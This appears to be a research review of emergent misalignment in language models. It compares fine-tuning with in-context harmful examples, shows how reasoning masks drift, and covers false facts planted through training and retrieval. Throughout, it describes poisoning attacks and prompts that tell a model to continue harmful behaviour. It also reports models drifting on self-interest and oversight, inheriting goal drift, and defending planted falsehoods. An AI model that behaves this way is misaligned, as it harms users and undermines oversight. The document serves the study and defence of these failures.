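The missing answers also weaken the null result. In a separate experiment, Kaplan found signs that more of the drift appears in the longest reasoning, and the long attempts are the ones missing here. The narrow interval therefore covers only the answers the model finished.

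Training data made up entirely of harmful answers is an extreme case. When 75% of the answers were harmful, training changed self-interest by only 1.2 points, which is within the noise, and the prompt changed it by 0.6. With reasoning on, training and prompting differed only when at least 90% of the training answers were harmful. A hospital with a few hundred bad answers among thousands would have seen no difference between the two methods on this test.

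### The same weights with reasoning off

Kaplan then switched the reasoning off and asked the same fine-tuned models again. The table shows drift on self-interest, in points, and the share of harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, on | Harmful medical answers, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
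| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

When 75% of the medical advice was harmful, the model that had seemed unaffected was 30 points less aligned, even though its weights were the same in both tests. The change in alignment at 25% could be noise, but the model's own medical advice had already started to get worse.

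Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode, showed a similar pattern, drifting 19 points when 75% of the advice was harmful and 31 points when all of it was. Training on risky financial advice had a larger effect, lowering the model's aligned rate by 41 points compared with training on prudent financial advice.

Kaplan also measured an internal signal associated with power-seeking. When 75% of the training advice was harmful, the signal had moved 71% of the way to its value in the all-harmful model, although the answers with reasoning on had hardly changed. This resembles the early warning in the OpenAI study, but the signal is not specific to harm. Training on correct advice also moved it, and harmful advice added a further shift about half as large. The model trained on correct advice was no less aligned on self-interest.

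Separate evidence suggests that the reasoning setting affects measured safety. In *SIGMA* (2026), models trained to reason about a written specification of good behaviour did worse on two or three of four alignment tests when the researchers disabled their reasoning. A hospital might therefore test its assistant with reasoning on, turn reasoning off to get faster answers, and end up deploying an untested configuration.

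### Why reasoning hides the drift

In a further experiment, Kaplan found that very little reasoning was enough to reduce the drift. Stopping the model's reasoning after 256 tokens, usually before it had finished, reduced the drift of the 75% model from 21 points to 5 and that of the all-harmful model from 40 to 20.

Fewer than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer, so the model does not seem to be planning to misbehave and then concealing it. In the all-harmful model, acceptable reasoning followed by a misaligned answer was more common.

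Reasoning pushes every model towards the top of the scale, where differences have less room to appear, and this explains part of the masking. Reasoning raised the aligned rate of the model trained on correct advice from 87.8% to 96.6%, which multiplies its odds of an aligned answer by about four. As a rough estimate, the same factor would raise the 75% model's rate from about 57% to about 84%, 12 points below the model trained on correct advice. The measured gap was 1.2 points, so the ceiling accounts for much of the masking but not all.

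Kaplan offers two other explanations. The training examples paired questions with direct answers and no reasoning, so the training may mostly have changed how the model answers directly. Alternatively, reasoning may restore some of the effect of the original safety training. When he replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated sentence, drift in the 75% model fell from 23 points to 15, compared with a fall to 5 with the model's own reasoning. This suggests that what the model writes matters and that having a reasoning phase may also help, although the effect of the filler was barely distinguishable from noise. Kaplan did not test the first explanation directly by training on answers that include reasoning.

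### Refusals lost after correct advice

Training on correct medical advice weakened both models' refusals but did not make either model less aligned on self-interest. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after this training, and Llama's fell by 19. The drop with reasoning on was smaller and within the noise.

Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and the 31-point difference is only about 11 of the 35 requests. That exceeds the 23 points his test can reliably detect in that setting, but Llama's loss is close to the detection limit. The direction of the results matches the other experiments on harmless training data.

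The drift figures exclude this loss because they are measured from the model trained on correct advice. The published results for the prompt are also measured against a clean version, so they don't show whether 100 correct exchanges also weaken refusals. A hospital with accurate data would care more about the effect of correct examples than the effect of harmful ones.

### How far the result supports the context route

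The two tests differ most in how many examples the model saw. Training showed it 6,000 examples twice, while the prompt contained 100. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effect of examples in a prompt can stay near zero and then rise steeply, so 500 examples could make the model less safe even if 100 appear not to.

It is also unclear whether training on 100 examples would have done anything. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-weight model on subsets of a collection of about 5,900 wrong answers to career questions. A random 5% (about 295 answers) caused as much misalignment as the full set, while a random 1% (59 answers) caused little. But the most influential 1%, repeated to fill a training run of the original length, produced most of the effect.

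Kaplan's 100 examples fall between those two amounts. Fine-tuning Qwen on exactly the 100 exchanges from the prompt would show whether the method or the number of examples made the difference. If that training also had no effect, the prompt's advantage in his experiment would be that it contained less bad advice. That advantage would still matter to a hospital that uses a short, fixed set of examples, but less to one whose assistant accumulates a long history.

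Kaplan also measured the prompt's effect only with reasoning on, where even a training set that was three-quarters harmful had no visible effect on self-interest. If reasoning before an answer masks the effect of training, it could also mask the effect of a prompt. The examples in the prompt were direct answers without reasoning, so a model answering directly might imitate them more readily. This is a guess, but testing it would require no new training.

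The model also seemed much more suspicious when the medical examples were in the prompt. Remarks about being tested appeared in its reasoning on 75% of probes when the examples were harmful and 39% when they were correct, compared with 11% to 15% for the unmodified model and the medical fine-tunes. Kaplan finds it somewhat reassuring that the condition with the most such remarks produced no drift, since this suggests that the remarks did not cause the drift elsewhere. But it also makes prompting harder to compare with fine-tuning. The model may have behaved well because 100 dangerous answers in a row looked like a test, and a few bad answers among a hospital's real ones might not raise that suspicion. This is only a possibility, since Kaplan cites research in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour.

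The choice of model and subject also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. With medical data, the correlation between model size and emergent misalignment was 0.90. The training that Kaplan used might therefore damage larger models more. The prompt could also be more harmful with a different model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, found that a Gemini model followed harmful demonstrations, though medical ones affected it far less than financial ones. Qwen3.5 did not follow the harmful demonstrations at all.

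I think the result is good evidence that 100 bad medical exchanges in the prompt do not make this model misbehave when it reasons and completes its answer, but much weaker evidence that prompting is generally safer than fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early often avoided misalignment in their experiments with code, because the models usually learned most of the task first. This was harder with medical data, where learning to give bad answers and becoming untruthful are difficult to separate.

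### Distance from the training data

A hospital that suspects its training data contains harmful advice needs to know which questions the trained model is likely to answer badly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that one can predict this before training by measuring how similar the model's internal representation of each question is to its representation of the training data.

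They ran the original model on every training question and recorded its activity at a middle layer as a list of numbers. Averaging these lists gives a centre, μ. For a new question q with internal activity h(q), the distance is

d(q) = 1 − cos(h(q), μ),

which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, or on insecure code, and had a model judge score their answers to 822 questions for evil. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average correlation between distance and evil was −0.73. In the untrained models it was close to zero. Questions near the training data therefore drew the worst answers.

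The figure is less impressive than it looks because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For the advice datasets, the freedom a question leaves in the answer could also explain the correlation. Questions that leave more freedom tend to lie closer to the training data, and that freedom may be what allows a harmful reply. The insecure code doesn't have this problem, because freedom and closeness to the training data were not strongly related there.

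The form of the data matters as well as its subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as computer code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that training on harmful documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same documents did. A hospital that converts its files into questions and answers before training may be choosing the riskier form.

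The distance account also helps explain why standard tests can miss the damage. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code in training, the same instruction still produced a rate of 22.3%. Dubiński and colleagues did not measure distances, but the pattern is what Li and colleagues would predict. If the bad answers in a hospital's training data all concerned anticoagulants, the model might give safe answers to test questions about ruling the world but harmful ones to questions about other drugs.

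Li and colleagues use the same method to argue that emergent misalignment differs from adopting an evil character. They compare models trained on insecure code with copies that lacked this training and were given either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between distance and evil for each.

| Model | Trained on insecure code | Told to be evil | Eight evil examples |
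|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.43 |

The pattern appears in all the trained models but not consistently in the prompted ones. The average of −0.08 for the evil instruction combines a strong negative correlation in Olmo with a strong positive one in Gemma, so it doesn't mean that distance was irrelevant. The comparison also covers only insecure code, so it doesn't show how a model trained on bad medical advice would differ from a prompted one.

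This is evidence against the idea that training replaces the assistant with a single evil character who behaves the same everywhere, though a model could still learn a character that appears only in certain settings. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training instead damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. After such training, their models gave more all-or-nothing answers to questionnaires when playing different roles, and less consistent answers when repeating the same role.

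The comparison with prompting is also weak because Li and colleagues measured distance from the insecure code. The prompted models had never seen that code, so there was little reason to expect their behaviour to depend on that distance. Measuring distance from the eight questions in the prompt would show whether bad examples in a prompt also do the most damage to answers to similar questions. If so, the hospital should first check questions close to its own material, whether it uses prompting or fine-tuning.

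## Harmful text presented as an example to follow or as a document to read

Harmful advice in a prompt can make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but the effect can depend on how the prompt presents the advice. Liu and colleagues gave one of Google's Gemini models the same eight pieces of harmful advice either as examples of how to answer or as documents to consult. The documents left its answers almost unchanged, while the examples made misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more frequent than the documents did. Several other leading models were unaffected either way.

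A prompt can present questions and answers as examples to imitate or as material to read. A hospital that fine-tunes on the same questions and answers doesn't have this choice, because the training makes every answer more probable, whether good or bad.

### Eight answers presented in two ways

Afonin and colleagues found that harmful examples in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier prompts of this kind put the harmful answers in question-and-answer blocks and ended with a space for the next answer. So the misalignment could have come from reading the harmful text or from the cue to continue the pattern.

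To test the two presentations separately, the researchers took answers from public collections of risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The demonstration version of the prompt gave eight questions with their harmful answers, then left a space for the answer to a new question. The document version gave the same eight answers word for word, without their questions, as snippets to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 questions, many of them on subjects such as wishes and philosophy.

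A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if

alignment < 30 and coherence ≥ 50.

Incoherent answers stayed in the total and counted as not misaligned. Without the coherence rule, the gap between the two versions was slightly larger.

One unusually potent set of eight answers could have produced the whole effect, so the researchers repeated the test with ten non-overlapping sets for each subject. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers and the gap in percentage points.

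| Subject of the advice | Demonstrations | Documents | Gap | Range over the ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 30.6 | 0.6 | 30.0 | 11–41 |
| Extreme sports | 32.3 | 0.8 | 31.6 | 20–44 |

The gap was positive for all ten sets. If presentation made no difference, each gap would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance of all ten having the same sign would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002.

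One of the test questions came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home when the harmful text had been presented as examples to follow. When the text had been presented as documents to read, Gemini suggested learning a few phrases of the local language and gradually building a community.

Some of the 64 questions concern money or physical danger, where a bad answer might just imitate the advice in the prompt. Removing those, along with questions on medicine, crime and people in acute distress, left 35. On these, finance demonstrations produced misaligned answers 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for finance documents. For sports, the rates were 31.4% and 1.4%. The researchers also tried 35 new questions designed to draw out bad traits, with four different prompt layouts. Demonstrations produced misaligned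 answers between 53% and 68% of the time. Documents produced none in seven of the eight combinations of layout and subject, and 11.4% in the other.

### Checking the judge

Two people rated 320 of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them, and a third settled their six disagreements. They rated 31.3% of the answers after financial demonstrations as misaligned, compared with the judge's 27.5%. For sports demonstrations, both rates were 26.3%. For documents, the human raters found 0% and 1.3% of answers misaligned, so the main result doesn't depend on the judge.

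The judge was less accurate in the follow-up experiments. One rater checked 80 of those answers, a sample that deliberately included many hard cases. The rater agreed with the judge on all 14 answers it had called misaligned but found another 20, all from prompts that told the model to continue the harmful behaviour. Of 11 Gemini answers to such prompts, the rater called all 11 misaligned and the judge only two. The rates below for these prompts are therefore probably too low. The rater found no misaligned answers to neutral prompts, which supports the near-zero rates reported for them.

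### Harmful content and an invitation to continue it

The two versions of the prompt differ in several ways at once. The documents have a heading, omit the questions and leave no open space. Liu and colleagues varied these features separately, using one set of eight financial answers.

| How the prompt presents the eight answers | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, with a space for the next answer | 37.5 |
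| Documents | 0.0 |
| Documents without the heading | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9 |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue its style | 52.3 |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0 |

The question-and-answer format had almost no effect when the answers were labeled as bad examples or as somebody else's. Calling the text a document gave no protection when the model was instructed to imitate it, and that combination produced the highest rate of all.

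The researchers also tested whether the instruction could do this by itself. They wrote safe documents on the same subjects, each within two words of the length of its harmful counterpart, and presented both kinds with and without the instruction to continue. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the 35 unrelated questions from the original set.

| Documents | Finance, neutral | Finance, continue | Sports, neutral | Sports, continue |
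|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.0 | 54.3 | 1.4 | 54.3 |
| Safe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The interaction is the extra effect of the instruction when the documents are harmful:

(54.3 − 0.0) − (0.0 − 0.0) = 54.3 points for finance,
(54.3 − 1.4) − (0.0 − 0.0) = 52.9 points for sports.

On these prompts, then, misalignment needed both harmful content and an invitation to continue it.

This result could simply reflect instruction-following, because a model that obeys a request to copy a reckless adviser will give reckless advice. Liu and colleagues accept that this would produce the same numbers. In a related test, describing a reckless character without giving any examples produced 68.8% misaligned answers for finance and 42.2% for sports. Instruction-following explains the effect of the original demonstrations less well, because they contained no instruction to imitate anything and still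 raised the rate by 30 points.

The result fits the view that a model treats its context as evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking. Eight reckless answers presented as the assistant's own suggest that the assistant is reckless, but the same answers are weak evidence of this when they are labelled as someone else's. Vetter and colleagues found a similar difference between training on documents and training on question-and-answer pairs.

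### Past replies and tool outputs

The demonstrations above were text inside a single user message. Chat models can also receive a conversation divided into turns, each labelled as coming from the user, the assistant or a tool, such as a search program. Liu and colleagues tested whether the apparent author of the harmful answers matters by placing those answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in tool outputs, with or without a final instruction to continue the pattern. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the 35 trait-eliciting questions.

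| Model and subject | Past replies, neutral | Past replies, continue | Tool outputs, neutral | Tool outputs, continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

Gemini followed the instruction wherever the answers appeared. Grok, xAI's model, followed it when the answers were presented as its own past replies, but almost never when they were presented as tool outputs. The instruction's effect on Grok was 34.3 points larger for past replies than for tool outputs in finance, and 17.1 points larger in sports. These differences are less certain than the main result because they rest on only three sets of answers. Their confidence intervals exclude zero, but their p-values, corrected for multiple tests, are 0.094 and 0.063.

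Gemini's low rate of misaligned answers when the harmful examples appeared as its own past replies, without an instruction, is harder to explain. On the same 35 questions, more than half of its answers were misaligned when the demonstrations were written out as text inside one message, compared with less than 5% when the harmful answers were in its conversation history. Perhaps the model continues the pattern when text ends with a blank to fill in, but treats a new turn as a separate question. If so, a hospital could reduce the risk from a bad worked example by placing its examples in earlier turns, though good examples might also have less influence there.

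### Most models tested did not follow the examples

Gemini was the most susceptible model by a wide margin. Grok gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after financial demonstrations and none after documents. Demonstrations of common false beliefs, a milder kind of bad content, led to misaligned answers 12.5% of the time in Grok and 6.2% in Kimi K2.5, though the financial advice had little effect on Kimi. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers after either demonstrations or documents.

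Those three zeros come from a quick screen with only 32 answers for each presentation. A model with Kimi's true rate of 6.2% would have about a 13% chance (0.938³²) of giving no misaligned answers in 32, assuming the answers are independent. The screen therefore rules out an effect as large as Gemini's in these models but could have missed a small one. Larger tests of older open-weight Qwen and Mistral models, some with up to 128 examples, also found no consistent gap. Many of those models refused or became incoherent.

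Adding examples did not make Gemini worse either. With two to eight financial demonstrations, about 40% of its coherent answers were misaligned. The rate fell to 27.4% with 16 examples and 7.8% with 64, while refusals rose. Bigelow and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but with different models and questions. The decline in Gemini was measured on a single sequence of examples, so the content of those examples or the length of the prompt might explain it. Still, a hospital that saw little effect from 64 bad examples could not assume that four would be safe.

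### The same presentation effect through retrieval

Liu and colleagues also built a library with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents. For each question, a search program fetched eight documents, and Gemini received the same eight either as evidence or with an instruction to follow the behaviour in them. About a quarter of the documents the program fetched for finance questions were harmful, compared with nearly half for sports questions.

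On questions about the library's subjects, the evidence version led to unsafe answers 1.0% of the time for finance and 2.6% for sports. With the instruction, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. The spread to unrelated questions was weaker. In finance, with the instruction, 4.5% of coherent answers were misaligned, compared with none without it, but the difference was not significant after correction. In sports, the rate with the instruction was 50%, but this came from only 22 answers.

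These low rates for documents presented as evidence do not contradict the finding that ordinary pages can weaken refusals, because users in those experiments made harmful requests, while the questions here were innocent. The usual retrieval prompt resembles the version that presents documents as evidence, but a hospital could accidentally present them as examples to follow. For instance, an assistant told to write discharge letters like the past letters it retrieves would imitate the bad ones too.

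### A system message that removed the effect

A system message is text the developer places before the conversation, and models learn to give it priority over what users write. Liu and colleagues tested whether one could protect Gemini from user messages that contained harmful answers and told it to continue them. One kind of attack gave the instruction openly, and another reworded it and falsely claimed special authority. Each pair of tests used the same user message with and without a system message that described the block of text as untrusted evidence.

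Without the system message, between 40.0% and 56.2% of the answers were misaligned. With it, none of the 105 answers in each of the four combinations of attack and subject were misaligned, though a true rate of up to about 3.5% in each combination is compatible with that result. The human rater agreed, finding 14 of 16 answers misaligned without the system message and none of 12 with it.

In a second version, tags in the user's message marked the harmful text as untrusted. With the tags alone, between 13.3% and 49.5% of answers were still misaligned. Adding a matching system message again reduced the rate to zero. Gemini could still use the text with this protection. In a separate test, it had to find a code that appeared only in the untrusted block, and with the system message it succeeded on all 64 attempts in every condition. Without the protection, one attack cut its successes to 15.

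This precaution is easy for a hospital to take, and no comparable sentence could tell a fine-tuned model to treat part of its training data only as evidence. But the experiment tested one model against fixed attacks, and an attacker who could study the system message and adapt might still succeed.

There is also evidence that a system message does not always outweigh a long history. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran models as agents in a simulated stock market. The system message set maximising profit as the goal, while other messages pressed for emissions cuts. Nearly all the newer models kept to the profit goal when they traded from the start. The researchers then had them take over after 30 steps from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning continued its drift, although nobody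 told them to imitate it. Models with extended reasoning generally resisted better, and GPT-5.1 was the most consistent.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system message after a model had traded for 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing the old goal without extended reasoning, but reliably switched to the new one with it. A model's obedience to the system message in a direct conflict with a user was also a poor predictor of whether it would inherit drift. When the next step continues the same task, the history alone may be enough to make the model carry on as before.

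### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

Dai and Patel found further evidence that past replies can change a model's behavior without an instruction to continue. They filled a conversation with earlier turns in which the assistant had helpfully answered a mix of harmful and harmless requests. They then made a new harmful request from a pool of 1,404 and recorded whether the model complied. Three of the four models complied more often when more of the earlier requests were harmful. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, hardly changed.

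Their outcome differs from emergent misalignment. A model that complies with a harmful request after seeing itself comply with other harmful requests is repeating the demonstrated behaviour. Liu's group asked innocent questions, so misalignment would appear only if the behaviour spread to something new. Past replies alone may be enough to make a model repeat a behaviour but too weak to make it spread.

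The main purpose of the study was to find out what a model learns from a mixture. If it learned only that the assistant complies, harmless examples would count as much as harmful ones, and only the total number would matter. The results ruled this out. To measure what harmless examples do, Dai and Patel fitted

log odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1),

where H is the number of harmful examples and B the number of harmless ones. If harmless examples have no effect, β₂ is zero.

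For Gemma-4-31B, β₂ was −0.20, so adding 32 harmless examples roughly halves the odds of complying (33^(−0.20) ≈ 0.5). A compliance rate of 50% would fall to about 33%. Llama-3.1-8B was similar, at −0.18. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed no clear effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, harmless examples increased compliance very slightly (β₂ = 0.03).

Harmless examples can leave a model safer than no examples at all. Llama complied with 33.8% of harmful requests when given no examples, but with only 15.8% when given 16 harmful examples scattered at random among 48 harmless ones. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges reinforce the character of a harmless assistant. The general pattern was the same when the requests in the harmless examples sounded dangerous or copied the sentence structure of harmful ones, so the models seem to have responded to whether the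 requests were actually harmful.

The order of the examples mattered almost as much as their number. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, next to the new request. Moving them to the beginning lowered compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In Gemma, 16 harmful examples placed after 48 harmless ones produced 51.1% compliance, while other arrangements of the same examples produced 22% to 32%. A hospital that adds good examples to dilute bad ones should therefore put the good ones last. An assistant with a long history may be most affected by its latest mistakes.

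Training also changes how harmless examples affect a model. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo that its developers had saved and published at successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless examples made the model more likely to answer harmful requests, with β₂ at 0.09. On the fitted formula, 32 such examples would raise the odds of an answer by about 38%. The effect disappeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and did not return after the final reinforcement learning stage.

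This suggests that preference training taught OLMo to distinguish being helpful from answering every request, though the evidence comes from a single model family. A hospital's own fine-tuning would come after all these stages and usually consists of more supervised training on helpful answers. It might therefore bring the earlier weakness back, and a prompt full of good examples would then make the adapted model less safe. The study did not test this combination.

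Models can also copy the wording of an example without copying its behavior. When every example began with the same neutral word, Llama used that word in 87% of its refusals and Gemma in almost none. An opening phrase that signalled willingness raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted the way it normally complies.

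### Why harmful past exchanges left Qwen unmoved

The experiments on presentation suggest several reasons why Kaplan saw no drift in Qwen3.5-9B. The prompt presented 100 harmful medical exchanges as the model's own past replies, with no instruction to continue them. Even Gemini, which readily follows demonstrations, gave few misaligned answers in that arrangement. Kaplan also asked about the model's own resources and oversight, and the harmful behavior would have had to spread well beyond medicine to affect those answers. But the change of subject can't be the whole explanation, because the model also gave no harmful answers to the new medical questions it completed.

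The subject and number of examples may also have weakened the effect. In a test with one set of answers per subject, 4.7% of Gemini's coherent answers were misaligned after medical demonstrations, compared with 40.0% after finance demonstrations. If longer prompts also weaken the effect in Qwen, 100 examples would be less effective than eight. In the mixed prompts, Kaplan put the harmful exchanges first and the correct ones last, which was the weaker order in the mixed-demonstration study. Order cannot explain the result when all 100 exchanges were harmful.

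Qwen3.5 may not respond to harmful examples however they are arranged, since it also gave no misaligned answers in the quick screen with demonstrations. But that screen did not use medical advice, and it does not explain why Qwen differs from Gemini. One possibility is that Qwen returns to its own preferences after a reply it did not write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading models do this, often without identifying the reply as foreign.

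Researchers have not found a cause inside the model either. In GPT-OSS-20B, Liu and colleagues found an internal signal that was stronger when harmful content came with an invitation to continue it. Suppressing the signal reduced misaligned answers no more clearly than changing the model's activity in random directions, and strengthening it did not cause misalignment. The signal may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

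To test whether the arrangement of the text protected Qwen, an experimenter could switch off the same model's reasoning and show it eight of Kaplan's medical exchanges as demonstrations, with a space left for its answer. Adding an instruction to continue would show whether Qwen can also resist an explicit invitation. None of these studies fine-tuned a susceptible model on the same answers that misled it in the prompt, which would be needed to compare prompting with fine-tuning.

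## False information planted in training data and in retrieved documents

One false document in a retrieval library can be enough to make even a leading commercial model give a wrong answer. Planting a false claim through training usually takes far more text, but the model may then keep supporting the claim when users dispute it and apply it to questions that don't mention it. False information is therefore easier to add to a document library than to a training set, and also easier to remove.

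Harmful advice barely changed Gemini's behavior when it was presented as a document. Presenting text this way protects much less against false facts, because retrieval is meant to make the model use the information in its documents.

### Three ways to implant a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used three methods to give Llama 3.3 70B false facts and measured how deeply the model believed each one. They wanted to know whether developers could control a model's beliefs for safety, but an attacker could use the same methods.

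The researchers tested 24 claims, one at a time. Some were plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true.

The simplest method was a system prompt. A Claude model wrote 20 prompts that argued for the fact as convincingly as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one.

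The next method, direct editing, changes the weights that link two ideas. For example, to plant the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, an editing program called AlphaEdit replaces the link to 350°F. The researchers split each description into single-sentence claims and edited the model to match them all.

The last method was training on synthetic documents. A language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other texts that supported the false fact. The researchers then used LoRA to train the target model on these texts and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They added the web pages so that the target model would not bring up the fact everywhere.

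### Testing the depth of a belief

A model can repeat a false sentence without using it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks that depended on the false fact only indirectly. After implanting the false cake temperature, they had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted and trained models both used the false temperature in these tasks. Prompting and training both worked for most kinds of fact, but direct editing mostly failed.

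The methods differed much more when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, they told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a Claude model argued against the false claim for four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the claim, but the trained model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the Claude model. Letting a trained Qwen model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the false belief either.

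Training worked less well for absurd claims. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. An ordinary probe classified most of the prompted and trained falsehoods as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller Llama model with both true and false implanted facts, separated most of the falsehoods from genuine knowledge, but not the most plausible ones implanted by training. Slocum and colleagues point out that the probe might respond to some quirk of the synthetic documents, so detecting a difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods.

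Direct editing may work better with simpler facts, because AlphaEdit suits a single association better than a story with many parts. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted claims of this kind, such as "aspirin is used to treat cancer", and found that the error spread to related answers.

The comparison between prompting and training is uneven. The prompted model had one system prompt, while the trained model had seen about 20 million tokens of supporting text. In the prompted model, the challenges also had to outweigh only other context, because the weights still held the true fact. This helps a hospital only if someone doubts the prompted falsehood, such as a pharmacist, who may then be able to talk the assistant out of it.

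### Warnings work better in a prompt than in training

Labelling harmful answers as bad examples stopped Gemini from imitating them, but a similar label had surprisingly little effect in training. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that the document was meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer version identified the false parts. Both notices weakened the models' belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the others. When the researchers asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models read the notice and correctly answered no.

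The documents also planted the false facts about as well whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

This could affect a hospital that trains a model on its incident reports. The model could learn a mistaken dose from a report even if the report clearly labels it as a mistake. Nobody has tested that case, and real reports would usually give the correct dose as well. But putting the reports in the model's context with a warning looks safer than training on them.

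One kind of label that did work was an instruction, at the start of the training conversations, to pretend that a false fact was true. The model stopped asserting the fact once the researchers removed the instruction. It had apparently learned to follow the instruction rather than learning the fact.

### One planted page

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced the attack on document libraries. When five false texts per question were added to a library of millions, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. Unlike the authentic pages that weaken refusals, these texts were written to deceive. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that this attack works only when the false texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved, and introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one false text.

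Several groups have since confirmed that one planted text can be enough. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *ToxicRAG* success rates of 61% to 91% against four models with four to eight billion weights. But their libraries were very small, with as few as 115 genuine passages for 100 questions, so the search program had few other passages to find.

Larger and newer models are not reliably safer. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tried five single-document attacks on eight models, using 100 questions from each of three collections. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. Against GPT-5.2, the most effective attack succeeded 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the collection. The range was 69% to 91% for GPT-5.5 but only 41% to 67% for the older GPT-4o.

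They also tested five defences on six of the models. The table gives the percentage success rate of the most effective attack against each defence, on questions people typed into Google.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 84 | 92 | 60 |
| Reword the question before searching | 78 | 89 | 98 | 54 |
| Tell the model to be sceptical | 86 | 24 | 20 | 28 |
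| Filter out passages that look inconsistent | 70 | 72 | 76 | 44 |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 20 | 16 | 21 | 10 |
| Compare the passages with the model's own knowledge | 77 | 68 | 9 | 62 |

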